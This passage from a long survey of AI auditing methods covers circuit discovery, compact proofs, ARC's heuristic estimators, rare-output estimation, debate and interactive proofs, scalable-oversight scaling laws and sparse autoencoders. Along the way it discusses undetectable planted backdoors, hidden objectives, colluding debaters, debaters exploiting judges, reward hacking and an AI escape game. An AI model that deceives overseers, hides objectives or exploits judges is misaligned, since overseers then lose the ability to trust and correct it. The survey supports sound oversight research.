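Choosing the smallest circuit would pick out component 1, but common tests for redundant parts can miss it. Components 1, 2 and 3 form a sufficient circuit that fails if any one is removed, so it looks as small as possible. Yet removing 2 and 3 together leaves component 1, which works alone. *An evaluation of circuit evaluation metrics* found the same problem in an influential set of tests for language-model circuits. A circuit can pass as faithful, complete and minimal while containing a smaller one that also passes.

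In trained models, the circuit that a method finds also depends on the examples it starts from. Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026) report in *Certified Circuits* that paraphrasing the prompts can change a language model's circuit markedly. To address this, they run the search 1,000 times, each time with some examples deleted at random, and keep a component only if nearly all the runs include it. With their usual settings for image models, they can guarantee with 99.9% confidence that adding, removing or replacing any one example would not change the decision about that component. In GPT-2 Small, an early language model with about 124 million parameters, their method cut the number of connections in the circuits for three tasks by 38 to 75%, with no loss of accuracy on similar prompts.

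The guarantee covers stability, and a stable circuit can still be unfaithful. On ImageNet-A, a set of difficult photographs, the full image model was right 7% of the time and the certified circuits were right 94% of the time. A faithful explanation of the model should reproduce its mistakes, but Anani and colleagues take the higher accuracy as evidence that the circuits capture the concepts well. They also tested each circuit only on pictures of its own class, so a circuit that always answered "crocodile" would get every crocodile picture right.

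### Whether trained networks are easier

Despite the hardness results, training may produce networks with a regular structure that makes explanations easier to find. The collision-avoidance networks are one example where the worst case did not occur. *MechRL* (2026) provides another kind of evidence, from an AI agent that learns to find circuits by removing connections from a model and is rewarded for staying faithful to the model's behaviour. After training on twelve behaviours, the agent found faithful circuits for new ones without a fresh search. This suggests that circuits for different behaviours share features that a search can exploit, but there is no guarantee that the agent's circuits are the smallest or that they match the model on every input.

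Adolfi and colleagues accept that trained networks could be easier in principle but think the evidence so far points the other way. Hadad and colleagues' experiments test this more directly, because they compare ordinary circuits with circuits that have a mathematical guarantee. They place a copy of the circuit beside the full network, feed both the same input, and use a verifier to prove that the two outputs stay within a set distance of each other. The proof covers three chosen images and every image that differs from one of them by no more than a small amount. For each network in the table, the researchers did this for at least 100 such groups of images and also ran an ordinary search that checked only the images themselves. (A filter is a pattern detector that a network applies across an image.)

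| Network's task | Parts searched | Ordinary circuits that stayed faithful nearby | Average time, ordinary search | Average time, certified search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steering a taxiing aircraft | 8 filters | 9.5% | 0.01 seconds | 3 minutes |
| Reading handwritten digits | 31 neurons | 19.2% | 0.3 seconds | 10 minutes |
| Recognising traffic signs | 48 filters | 27.6% | 0.1 seconds | 17 minutes |
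| Recognising objects | 72 filters | 46.5% | 0.2 seconds | 50 minutes |

All the certified circuits stayed faithful, and they were only slightly larger than the ordinary ones. On the digit network, Hadad and colleagues could also prove in some runs that the circuit was the smallest possible. If removing a certain group of neurons always breaks the match with the full network, every faithful circuit must contain at least one neuron from that group. Three such groups with no neuron in common would prove that a faithful circuit needs at least three neurons, so a faithful circuit with exactly three would be the smallest possible. Chaitin's limit does not rule out such proofs, because a network has only finitely many circuits.

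These results support the reply only for very small networks. The digit network has 10,479 parameters. The traffic-sign network is the largest of the four, and its layer sizes imply about 273,000 parameters, so a trillion-parameter model is more than three million times larger. The certified searches took thousands of times longer than the ordinary ones, even though each proof covered only small changes to three images. Hadad and colleagues expect their method to reach larger networks as verifiers improve, but acknowledge that verification is still limited for leading models. Kaulen and colleagues call neural network verification an open problem. The ordinary searches failed more than half the time on every network, although nobody had designed these networks to be hard to explain.

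An auditor may also face a model that someone deliberately designed to be hard to explain, in which case the worst case matters more than the typical one. Cryptographic results show that, under standard assumptions, a developer can plant some behaviours that no efficient test can detect. Because no practical examination of the finished model could rule these out, an auditor would need evidence about how the developer trained it.

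## How understanding shortens a proof about a network

If a network has a finite number of possible inputs, anyone with enough computing time can prove how often it is right by running it on all of them. Forty yes-or-no inputs have about a trillion combinations. But if someone first shows that only ten of the forty can affect the output, 1,024 runs are enough, which makes the proof about a billion times shorter. Exact verification is intractable for networks in general, but understanding how a particular network works might make it feasible for that one.

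Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, tested the idea on transformers small enough for them to work out what most of the parts do.

### Finding the largest of four numbers

Researchers trained 151 transformers to read four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and output the largest. Each model has one layer with one attention head and, going by its dimensions, 8,320 parameters. On average, the models were right on 99.92% of the 16.8 million possible inputs.

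The models do the task in two steps. The attention head first divides its attention among the four numbers, and a number's share grows by a factor of about 3.4 for each increase of one in its size. If the numbers are 17, 52, 8 and 30, nearly all the attention goes to 52. The head then copies the number it attends to into the output. The order of the numbers hardly matters, and neither does a path from the last number to the output that bypasses the head. Gross and colleagues worked this out from one model and confirmed it with measurements on all 151.

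Each of their proofs has two parts. The first is a mathematical argument that a certain program, given the parameters of any model of this design, never returns a figure higher than the model's true accuracy. The second is a run of that program on the model in question. Because the argument is short, they measure a proof's length by the number of arithmetic operations in the run. A mistaken explanation of the model can make the guaranteed accuracy too low to be useful, but never higher than the true accuracy.

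| Proof | Operations | Guaranteed accuracy, average of 151 models |
|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 140 trillion | 99.92% |
| Check combinations of three numbers | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Check combinations of two numbers | 2 million | 70.2% |

The brute-force proof in the first row uses no understanding of the network. Each extra number in the list would make the proof more than 64 times longer, and four numbers was the most that Gross and colleagues could practically handle.

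The second proof relies on the model having only one attention head, which blends contributions from the four numbers. For the sequence 17, 52, 8, 30, the program keeps the largest number, 52, and the last, 30, and fills the other places with copies of a single number from the sequence, as in 17, 52, 17, 30 or 8, 52, 8, 30. If the model is right on all the simplified versions, it must be right on the original, roughly because the original is a blend of them. The program therefore checks at most 64³, or 262,144, combinations of the largest number, the last number and one other. It assumes the least favourable order for each, and it saves more work by multiplying the model's matrices together once and reusing the results.

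The third proof also uses the fact that the head gives small numbers little attention, whatever the last number is. The program therefore treats all numbers well below the largest as one group and assumes the most harmful member of the group is present. It makes similar worst-case assumptions about other parts of the model, and these can be too pessimistic. Suppose one part adds y to a score, another subtracts y, and y can be anything from −10 to 10. The total is always 0, but a program that takes the worst case of each part separately gets −20. Gross and colleagues found a way to account for much of this cancellation. Without it, the third proof guarantees only 34.9%.

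### Understanding, faithfulness and leftover errors

They tried 102 proof strategies, 100 of them variants of the third. Shorter proofs generally needed more understanding, which they measured by counting the numbers someone would still have to look up to describe the model's behaviour fully, assuming the explanation behind the proof is correct. A lower count means more understanding. Brute force leaves about a billion such numbers, the second proof about 16,000 and the third about 8,000. The pattern is weaker among the short proofs, where one variant leaves half as many numbers as the third proof but takes about twice as many operations.

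More faithful explanations also gave better guarantees. Some of the short proofs assume that attention depends only on the size of the number attended to. This is nearly true of every model, and the models for which it was closer to true got higher guarantees from proofs of the same length. For one type of proof, how closely the assumption held accounted for about 41% of the variation in guarantees between models. An auditor could use the guarantee to grade an explanation without judging how plausible it sounds.

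Small errors stopped Gross and colleagues from shortening the proofs in some other ways. In one attempt, they replaced several matrices in the attention step with simple, close approximations. They couldn't explain the remaining errors, so they had to assume in the proof that these combined in the worst possible way. The resulting limit on the total error was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, which made the guarantee worthless. A deeper network has more steps at which this can happen, and Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short explanation of why the errors don't build up.

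The method is far from applicable to models in use. Gross and colleagues' transformers lack the multilayer networks that real language models contain, and a trillion-parameter model is about 120 million times larger. An accuracy guarantee would also be a weak safety claim. Even the 95.3% guarantee allows nearly 800,000 wrong answers out of 16.8 million, although the models make only about 13,000. It also doesn't identify which inputs cause the wrong answers. To deal with the leftover errors, Gross and colleagues suggest replacing worst-case proofs with reasoned estimates.

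### The presumption of independence

Suppose a calculation adds up 10,000 errors, each either +1 or −1. Someone who knows nothing else about the errors can prove only that the total is between −10,000 and 10,000. If the signs are unrelated, the total will typically be about 100 above or below zero. Christiano, Neyman and Xu of the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit research group, study estimates made by assuming that things are unrelated in *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (2022). Under their rule, people who know how likely two events are, but nothing about how they are related, multiply the two probabilities to estimate the chance of both, and revise the estimate if someone finds a connection.

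Their main example is twin primes, which are primes that differ by 2, such as 11 and 13. There are 78,498 primes below a million, so a random number in that range is prime with probability 0.0785. If x and x + 2 were independent, both would be prime with probability 0.0785², or 0.00616, which gives about 6,160 pairs. But if x is an odd prime, x + 2 is odd too, which doubles its chance of being prime. Accounting for divisibility by 3, 5 and larger primes lowers that chance. Together, these effects raise the estimate by 32%, to just over 8,100, compared with the true number of 8,169.

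The same reasoning can fail completely. It also predicts about 6,160 pairs of primes that differ by 1, but the only such pair is 2 and 3, because one of any two consecutive numbers is even. Christiano and colleagues point out that the probabilities in these arguments account for chance but not for a connection that everyone has missed.

Christiano and colleagues want a program that takes a question and a set of such arguments and returns a best guess, much as a proof checker takes a theorem and a proof and returns a verdict. They list six properties it should have, including that repeating an argument makes no difference, and know of no program that has them all. *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (2024) adds that the program should not be able to predict its own errors. Christiano and colleagues also expect that valid arguments will sometimes make an estimate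 worse. A developer could exploit this by submitting only the arguments that make its model look safe.

### Outputs too rare to sample

Despite these problems, assuming independence can help auditors estimate probabilities too small to observe. ARC's *Competing with sampling* describes a catastrophe that requires three conditions, each with a probability of one in a million. If the conditions are independent, the catastrophe has a probability of 10⁻¹⁸. Measuring that directly would take about 10¹⁸ runs of the model, but three million runs are enough to estimate the probability of each condition separately. If the conditions always occurred together, however, the true probability would be one in a million, a trillion times higher than the estimate.

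Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, tested several methods for estimating how often a particular token would be a language model's top prediction on random inputs. The models had one, two or four layers, and the inputs were sequences of 21 to 34 tokens, such as scraps of Python code ending in a colon. The tokens they chose had probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. They measured these probabilities with about 4.3 billion runs, but allowed each method only 65,536.

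Two of the methods search for inputs that produce the token, then weight them to correct for the search. If the search makes an input turn up 1,000 times more often than it normally would, each appearance counts as one thousandth of an appearance. Another method, which doesn't need to find an input that produces the token, records the activations just before the model's output, splits each into two uncorrelated parts, and combines every first part with every second part as if they were independent. This turns 65,536 samples into 4.3 billion artificial ones.

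All three methods beat ordinary sampling, and the searches did best. But a search can fail if the trigger is hard to find. Hilton (2025), in *Low probability estimation*, gives the example of a model that behaves normally until it detects that the year is 2032. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, report that searches often estimate a probability of zero for the rarest outputs. The recombining method tends to overestimate these probabilities, because two quantities can be uncorrelated without being independent. An overestimate is usually the safer mistake in an audit for catastrophic risks. Parulekar and Liu's own method is less biased, but the recombining method sometimes beat it when they penalised underestimates heavily.

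These experiments all used small models, random text and a single output token. Wu and Hilton acknowledge that this setup is unrealistic, because a developer could filter out a dangerous token, and the behaviour people worry about involves long outputs or actions in the world.

### Estimating from the parameters alone

ARC has since tried to estimate the behaviour of simpler networks without running them. For example, a unit might compute 3a + 4b and replace any negative result with 0. If a and b are independent and follow bell curves with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, then 3a + 4b follows a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 5, because 3² + 4² = 5². A standard formula then gives the unit's average output as 5/√(2π), or about 2, without anyone having to try values of a and b. Deeper in a network, the activations no longer follow bell curves exactly, so ARC's method keeps track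 of their averages, their correlations and how far they depart from bell curves at each layer.

*Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) applied the method to networks with random parameters and layers 256 units wide. With two hidden layers, the best versions were about 1,000 times as efficient as sampling, measured by accuracy for a given number of arithmetic operations. With four hidden layers (about 330,000 parameters), they were 10 to 100 times as efficient. With eight, the most elaborate versions did worse than sampling. The code is not yet optimised and often takes longer to run than sampling.

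The method did especially well on rare events. Wu and colleagues estimated probabilities of around one in 570,000 with a typical error below 30%, using about as much computation as 5,695 runs of a four-layer network. The method beat the alternatives for probabilities down to nearly one in 57 million. ARC has launched a public contest to improve on these results for random networks.

### From random networks to trained ones

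An auditor needs estimates for trained networks, but the method does not yet work for them. It ignores the more complicated relationships between activations. These relationships are small in a wide random network, but ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* explains that some can become important during training, so the estimator would need extra information about which ones to track.

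ARC hopes to collect this information by monitoring the training process and recording structure as it forms. In *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026), Michael Winer of ARC explains why the finished parameters may not be enough. Most cryptographers believe that people can scramble any program so thoroughly that no one can feasibly learn more from its code than from running it. If a developer did this to a model, an outside auditor would need evidence about its training. The same is true of planted behaviours that no test can detect. Winer also writes that ARC would need a way to handle real users' inputs and a definition of the behaviour it wants, and that it has spent very little time on either.

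ARC does not expect people to understand the explanations its estimators would use. An explanation could be as long and as incomprehensible as the model itself, and only a program would read it. In ARC's main proposal, the program would not need to be able to verify the explanation. The overseer would receive a probability of catastrophe and would have to trust the process that produced the explanation. Even tiny networks are hard to understand completely. ARC's *AlgZoo* (2026) presents trained models with 8 to 1,408 parameters, and the largest that ARC's researchers think they more or less fully understand has 32.

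David Matolcsi, a former ARC researcher, argues in *Obstacles in ARC's agenda* that a program looking for explanations must decide how much effort to spend on each part of a model, and that nobody knows how to make it do this. A later reply to the post argues that ARC's newer plan avoids the problem. In *Returning to ARC*, Paul Christiano, who returned to lead the group in 2026, gives it about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI makes its work obsolete. Christiano also admits that the only way to find out how often OpenAI's GPT-5.6 solves a given kind of maths problem is to run it.

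For models in use, the practical advances are in running them more efficiently. In May 2026 Aranguri and Pernice of Goodfire, an interpretability company, published a method for predicting rare failures of language models with 30 times fewer runs. If that saving held for any failure rate, an auditor who could do a million runs could look for failures that occur about once in 30 million requests. A service with a billion daily requests would still have about 33 such failures a day.

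## How a weak judge can check a strong prover

An overseer in an interactive proof need not trust the other side at all, unlike a user of ARC's estimators. A strong prover argues for a claim, and a much weaker verifier asks questions that the prover cannot predict. MIT's lecture notes *SumCheck* (2026) give two conditions. An honest prover must convince the verifier of a true claim at least two times in three, and no prover, however powerful, may convince the verifier of a false claim more than one time in three. The verifier can make both kinds of error as rare as needed by repeating the exchange and taking the majority result.

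### A run of the sumcheck protocol

Suppose a program has two inputs, x and y, each 0 or 1, and fails if either is 1. It fails on three of the four possible input pairs, but a dishonest prover claims that it fails on only two. The formula x + y − xy equals 1 when the program fails and 0 when it works. The formula also has values at points that are not possible inputs, and the verifier uses these points to catch the lie. At x = 5 and y = 3, for example, the formula gives −7, which counts as 94 because all arithmetic uses remainders after division by 101.

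1. The verifier asks for the total over both values of y, as a formula in x. The true answer is x + 1, which gives 1 and 2 for the two values of x and so adds up to 3. That would expose the prover, who sends 2x instead. This gives 0 and 2, which add up to 2, as claimed.
2. The verifier picks a random number for x, say 5. The prover's formula gives 10, so the prover is now committed to a total of 10 over the two values of y when x is 5. The true total is 6.
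3. The verifier asks for the program's formula with x fixed at 5. The true answer is 5 − 4y, which adds up to 6. The prover sends 4 + 2y, which gives 4 and 6 and adds up to 10.
4. The verifier picks a random number for y, say 3. The prover's formula gives 10. The verifier works out the original formula at x = 5 and y = 3, gets −7, or 94, and rejects the claim.

In each round, the true and false formulas are both straight lines, and two different lines meet in at most one point. If the verifier had happened to pick x = 1, where 2x and x + 1 agree, the prover could have answered truthfully from then on and escaped detection. The chance of this is at most 1 in 101 per round, or 2 in 101 overall.

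The verifier could easily have run this program on all four combinations of inputs. A program with 40 binary inputs has about a trillion combinations, but the protocol would take only 40 rounds, and the verifier would still evaluate the formula just once. If the verifier also picked from about 2¹²⁸ numbers instead of 101, a false claim about a similarly simple formula would have less than a 1 in 10³⁶ chance of passing. The prover would still have to add up the trillion values.

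### IP = PSPACE and the PCP theorem

Adi Shamir used sumcheck to prove that IP = PSPACE. IP is the class of problems for which a fast verifier can check a "yes" answer through an interactive proof. PSPACE is the class a computer can solve using memory that grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size, however long the computation takes. PSPACE includes NP, coNP, the second level of the polynomial hierarchy and the counting problems. In principle, a prover could therefore convince an auditor that a given reason for a network's decision is the smallest sufficient one, even if the auditor could never have found it.

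The theorem sets no limit on the prover's computing time. According to the MIT notes, Shamir's prover may need time exponential in the memory that the original computation used. In later protocols the prover needs much less time, at least for computations that consist of a small number of parallel stages.

The PCP theorem concerns proofs written down in advance. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) explains that the solution to any NP problem can be rewritten so that a verifier learns something useful about its correctness by reading only three randomly chosen bits. An ordinary proof may have a single wrong line among a million, which a spot check would almost certainly miss. The rewriting spreads any error across the whole text, so a few dozen spot checks can make the verifier nearly certain whether the solution is correct. The prover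 must commit to the text before the verifier chooses where to look.

Both theorems apply only to claims with an exact mathematical definition. Brown-Cohen and colleagues note that both are false for computations that can consult a black box, such as a person's judgement. The last step of the sumcheck run partly shows why. The verifier evaluated the formula at x = 5, but a person who can say whether a contract clause is fair (1) or unfair (0) has no answer for a clause whose fairness is 5. Chen, Kalai and Xi add in *How to Avoid Debate* (2026) that if a conclusion depends on every one of many human answers, the verifier has to check them all.

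### Debate before a human judge

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed adding a second prover. Two AI systems each answer a question, then take turns making short statements. A human judge decides which system said the most true and useful things. The game is zero-sum, and developers would train both systems to win. The proposal depends on the claim that in this game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie".

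A debate can be short even when the full argument is enormous. Suppose Alice claims that there are 78,499 primes below a million, which is one too many. She must also say how many lie in each half of the range, and her two numbers must add up to 78,499. The true numbers, 41,538 and 36,960, add up to 78,498, so at least one of hers is false. Bob picks a half with a false count, Alice divides it in two, and they repeat the process. After 20 halvings, they disagree about whether a single number is prime. The judge tests that number and checks Alice's addition at each step, but never looks at the other 999,999 numbers. This is enough because a false total must have a false part, and Bob can choose which part to challenge.

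Irving and colleagues prove that a debate with perfect players and a fast judge can settle any question in PSPACE, while a judge who can only check a single system's answer is limited to NP. The debate result still holds when the judge is a black box, unlike IP = PSPACE. *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) proves that the number of bits the judge needs to inspect grows only with the logarithm of the problem's size.

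In an early experiment, two programs debated which handwritten digit a picture showed. The judge, a small image classifier, saw only the pixels they revealed, one at a time. With six pixels revealed, debate raised the judge's accuracy from 59.4% to 88.9%.

The theorem assumes debaters with unlimited computing power and a judge who never errs on the final step. Chen and colleagues also object that debate needs two systems of equal ability, at least one of which has a reason to be truthful. If Bob could not count primes as well as Alice, he would not know which half to challenge.

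### Flaws that neither side can find

Bob may be unable to find the flaw even if he is as capable as Alice. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a very large number that is the product of two primes. A quick test shows that the number is not prime, but nobody knows a fast way to find its factors. Alice claims that it is prime. She divides the possible factors up to its square root into, say, a thousand ranges and states, for each range, that it contains no factor. Exactly one of these statements is false. Bob knows from the quick test that there is a false statement, but neither he nor Alice can tell which one it is. If he attacks a range at random, he will almost certainly pick a true statement and lose.

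Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano named this the obfuscated arguments problem in 2020, after it came up in human debates about physics questions. The judge cannot simply side with whoever says there must be a mistake somewhere, because a dishonest debater can say the same about a long and correct argument.

Doubly-efficient debate, proposed by Brown-Cohen and colleagues in 2023, avoids the problem by making Alice write out her whole argument in steps that a person could check. Bob names one step as wrong, and people judge only that step. An honest debater needs only a realistic amount of computing, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power. For example, Alice might review the research on whether caffeine helps students learn and leave out a study because it has a clear flaw. She must predict what share of people would agree about the flaw, say three-quarters. If Bob objects, human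 raters judge whether the study has the flaw, and Alice wins if the share who agree with her is close enough to her prediction.

The number of human judgements does not grow with the length of the argument, but it can be very large. It rises with the square of K, which measures how much small shifts in people's answers change the conclusion. With the constants in the published protocol and K = 1, one disputed step would take about 20 million judgements, though a sharper proof might lower this number. The debaters must also be able to predict human answers accurately. Recursive debate was supposed to make it unnecessary to write out the whole argument, which may be far too long to write out in steps that people can check.

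Prover-estimator debate, the 2025 proposal, still has Alice repeatedly split her claim into subclaims, but Bob now gives a probability for each one instead of choosing one to attack. Alice then picks a subclaim and says whether Bob's probability for it is too high or too low. They repeat this with the chosen subclaim until they reach a question that a person can answer. Alice earns a reward only if she is right about the direction of Bob's error, and the reward grows with the size of the error. In the example with the large number, Bob can give each range a one-in-a-thousand chance of containing a factor. Alice doesn't know where the factor is either, so she can't find an estimate that is far wrong, and she earns almost nothing.

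Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that Bob can always find estimates that hold up on average, using somewhat more computing than Alice. The computing he needs rises steeply with the number of subclaims in each split, so the splits have to be small. An earlier version of the paper had a mistake in the main theorem. Three researchers found and corrected it, and have since joined as authors.

An honest Alice is sure to win only if she can answer every subclaim and her argument is stable, meaning that small changes in the probabilities of the subclaims have little effect on the conclusion. The claim that most studies support a drug can be stable. If two-thirds of them do, up to a sixth of all the studies could be flawed without changing the majority. But many safety claims are fragile. If Alice argues that none of a model's million components contains a backdoor, a single exception makes her wrong.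 Splitting the components in half 20 times would leave her a guaranteed reward of only about one in two million. By the paper's formula, Bob might then need to consult a system like Alice trillions of times to keep his errors below that level, which would be more work than examining all million components.

Chen and colleagues show that one prover is enough, without a second debater, if changing a small fraction of the human answers would not change the conclusion. If the conclusion would hold despite errors in 1% of the answers, the number of judgements needed is some fixed multiple of 100, almost regardless of the length of the computation. They suggest making conclusions robust by asking several people each question and taking the majority answer. This protects against a careless answer, but the claim about the backdoor would still depend on every component.

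### Experiments with human and AI judges

Experiments usually compare debate with consultancy, in which a single adviser argues for one answer. *Confirmation bias* (2025) explains that researchers tell the adviser which answer to defend, and that this answer is correct half the time. A judge who always believes the adviser therefore scores 50%.

*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes et al., 2024) tested debate with questions about a text that the debaters could read and the judge could not. With debate, the stronger AI judges reached 75.6% accuracy, compared with 92.5% for an expert judge. Judges became more accurate when the debaters were made more persuasive, but less accurate when consultants were, because persuasion helped consultants most when they were defending the wrong answer.

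The debaters had an obvious advantage over the judge because they could read the hidden text and quote from it. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) report that later work found debate did not consistently beat asking the judge directly when the debaters and the judge had the same information. Their own experiments, and those of Rahman and colleagues (2025) in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, measured judges' beliefs before the debate to show whether it improved them.

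| Study | Judges and subject | Method | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rahman and colleagues | People, COVID-19 claims | Debate | 63.2% | 70.1% |
| Rahman and colleagues | People, COVID-19 claims | Consultancy | 61.4% | 60.0% |
| Carro and colleagues | People, science and technology | Debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Carro and colleagues | People, science and technology | Consultancy | 51.3% | 48.8% |
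| Carro and colleagues | People, science and technology | Debate, then a weighted vote | 45.8% | 65.3% |
| Carro and colleagues | GPT-5.2, science and technology | Debate | 84.9% | 90.4% |
| Carro and colleagues | Claude Sonnet 4, science and technology | Debate | 85.3% | 78.9% |

Carro and colleagues recruited 507 people for five experiments on subjects that few of them knew well, such as the history of supersonic aircraft. Each judge chose between two statements, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. The judges' accuracy rose to 57.6% after the debate, a statistically significant gain, but they had started below the 50% expected from guessing. The percentages fit a group of 92 people, of whom 15 more were right afterwards than before, and in a group of that size 57.6% is not clearly better than chance. When judges read a debate on one question and then answered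 a related one, their accuracy rose from 50.6% to 58.4%, which could easily be luck.

Judges in a debate see an argument for each answer, while judges in a consultancy see an argument for only one. The benefit of debate may therefore come from seeing both arguments rather than from the exchange between the debaters. It would be fairer to compare debate with a baseline in which judges see two separate arguments with no exchange. *Confirmation bias* reports that an earlier study included this baseline and found it was the strongest of those it tested.

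Debate helped some AI judges and harmed others. Carro and colleagues found that panels of AI judges did no better, even with more members. When all the judges on a panel were the same model, the only judge with the right answer gave it up more often than the only judge with the wrong answer corrected it. In another 2026 study, Elasky and colleagues found that debate helps only if the debaters are better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones.

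Some researchers have begun to train models by debate. According to a review by Carro and colleagues, Wells and colleagues used a weaker AI judge to train debaters on mathematics. The debaters became more accurate but also learned to exploit the judge's weaknesses. Kenton and colleagues found that debate training led to less reward hacking than ordinary training on AI feedback. In reward hacking, a model scores well by exploiting flaws in the scoring.

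### Wider gaps and chains of overseers

In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) studied how an overseer's chances of success change as its opponent becomes more capable. They had AI models of different strengths play four games, usually with the weaker model as the overseer. They measured general ability with Elo ratings from a public site where people compare chatbots. They then fitted lines relating general ability to skill in each role, and used these to estimate the overseer's chance of success against an opponent rated 400 points higher. In an ordinary contest, a player with a 400-point lead wins about ten games in eleven.

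| Game | What the overseer must do | Estimated success |
|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Find the one hidden enemy in a group of six players | 13.5% |
| Debate | Pick the correct side after three rounds | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | Notice a fault planted in a short program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping in a simulated company | 9.4% |

Debate looks by far the most successful, but a judge who guesses at random wins half the time, whereas a random player almost never wins the other games. Success rates generally fall further as the gap grows, with debate levelling off near 50%.

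These figures already assume the best possible chain of overseers, in which a trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, which then becomes the trusted overseer of the next. Each step covers a smaller gap, but every step has to succeed, so four steps that each succeed 90% of the time give only a 66% chance overall. Engels and colleagues found that a chain helps when overseers have an advantage over opponents of equal general ability. In some favourable cases, their model predicts that a chain raises the chance of success from about 5% to about 95%. When the opponent has the advantage, a single step is usually best.

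The best number of links also depends on which side gains more from greater ability. In Mafia, Debate and Wargames, overseers gained more, so longer chains worked better as the gap in ability widened. In Backdoor Code, attackers gained more, and a two-link chain was best only for a middle range of gaps. Stronger attackers were more likely to write backdoors that worked, but they were no better at hiding them.

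The estimates assume that each link succeeds or fails independently of the others. But a model that learned to deceive its overseer in one link would be the overseer in the next, so a single failure could corrupt the rest of the chain. The games are also crude stand-ins for oversight, because the researchers told models to deceive instead of training them to, and people would often find the planted backdoors obvious.

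### Biased judges and claims without steps

Repeating an interactive proof makes a wrong verdict less likely because the verifier's errors are random, but human judges often make the same error. In the debate experiment by Carro and colleagues, only 41.3% of judges started with the right answer, so a larger jury voting before the debate would have been more likely to choose the wrong one. A debater trained to win can learn which mistakes people often make and exploit them. More varied juries may help, but the 2023 theorems on doubly-efficient debate do not cover a judge who is consistently wrong about certain questions.

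AI judges have biases of their own. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) asked five models to check restaurant recommendations against a customer's requirements. The models could always see the evidence, and they caught at least 99% of the planted errors. But the model most prone to rejecting recommendations wrongly rejected 96% of the correct ones when they came with a detailed account of how someone had supposedly checked them, compared with 58% when they came without one. A debater who only had to cast doubt on a correct answer would have an advantage with such a judge.

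The two debaters could also cooperate against the judge. If both are copies of a model with a hidden objective, each may know about it and prefer to keep it secret. The rules reward Bob for exposing Alice, but this works only if Bob cares more about winning than about the hidden objective. Auditors can't assume this, because they are trying to find out what he cares about.

Finally, many claims about a model do not divide into agreed steps. The number of primes below a million is the sum of the numbers in the two halves of that range, but nobody has a similar rule for deriving "this model has no hidden objective" from statements about the model's parts. Alice could win the argument about every part that Bob mentions and still be wrong about the whole model, because a hidden objective might depend on how the parts work together. Some of a model's knowledge may also be like Cook Ding's skill,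 with no chain of reasons to show a judge. Even a debate about a single part requires the debaters and the judge to agree on what that part is and what it does.

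## Breaking a model into parts that can be labelled

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability look for parts of a model that can be labelled and try to work out what each one does. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) divides this work into three steps: taking the network apart, forming a hypothesis about what each part does, and testing the hypotheses. By the paper's definition, people understand how a network makes decisions if they can use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, or to achieve some other practical goal with it.

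An auditor could hold each labelled part, such as "Texas" or "state capital", in mind as a single chunk. This only works if each part has a label people can understand and few enough parts matter at once.

### Superposition

The obvious parts to label are neurons, the individual units inside a network's layers, each with a single number as its activation. Early results were discouraging. One neuron in an image model responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. In 2023, Anthropic researchers rated the neurons of a small language model on a scale from 0 to 14, and the median neuron scored 0, meaning the rater could form no hypothesis about it. The same year, an OpenAI project found only about 1.7% of a language model's neurons interpretable, even by its most generous measure.

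The leading explanation was superposition, the hypothesis that a network represents more features than it has neurons by giving each feature a direction in the space of activations. For example, a layer with two activations that must represent three features can use three directions 120 degrees apart: (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). If only the first feature is present, with strength 2, the activations are (2, 0). To read a feature, the next layer multiplies each activation by the matching number in the feature's direction and adds the results. This gives 2 for the first feature and −1 for each of the others, and a ReLU unit turns the negative numbers into 0.

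If the first two features are both present with strength 2, the activations are (1, 1.74), and each feature reads as about 1, half its true strength. Superposition therefore works best when few features are present at once. It also works better with more dimensions. The directions in this example overlap by 50%, but two random directions in a space of 10,000 dimensions typically overlap by only about 1%, so that space can hold far more than 10,000 features.

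If networks store features this way, an auditor cannot learn much from a single neuron. In the example, the first activation depends on all three features, so the auditor cannot tell from its value alone which of them is present.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

A sparse autoencoder is a second network that researchers train to recover the features from the activations. It works as follows:

1. Researchers run the model on a large amount of text and record its activations at one layer.
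2. The first half of the autoencoder, the encoder, gives every feature in a large dictionary a score. It multiplies the activations by the feature's weights, adds up the results and a constant, and replaces a negative total with 0.
3. The second half, the decoder, holds one direction for each feature. It multiplies each direction by that feature's score and adds them all up, which gives an approximate copy of the original activations.
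4. Training adjusts the weights, constants and directions to minimise ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ fᵢ. Here x is the list of activations, x̂ is the copy, fᵢ is the score of feature i (assuming every direction has length 1) and λ sets the penalty for using features.
5. Researchers look up the texts that gave a feature its highest scores and name the feature after what those texts have in common.

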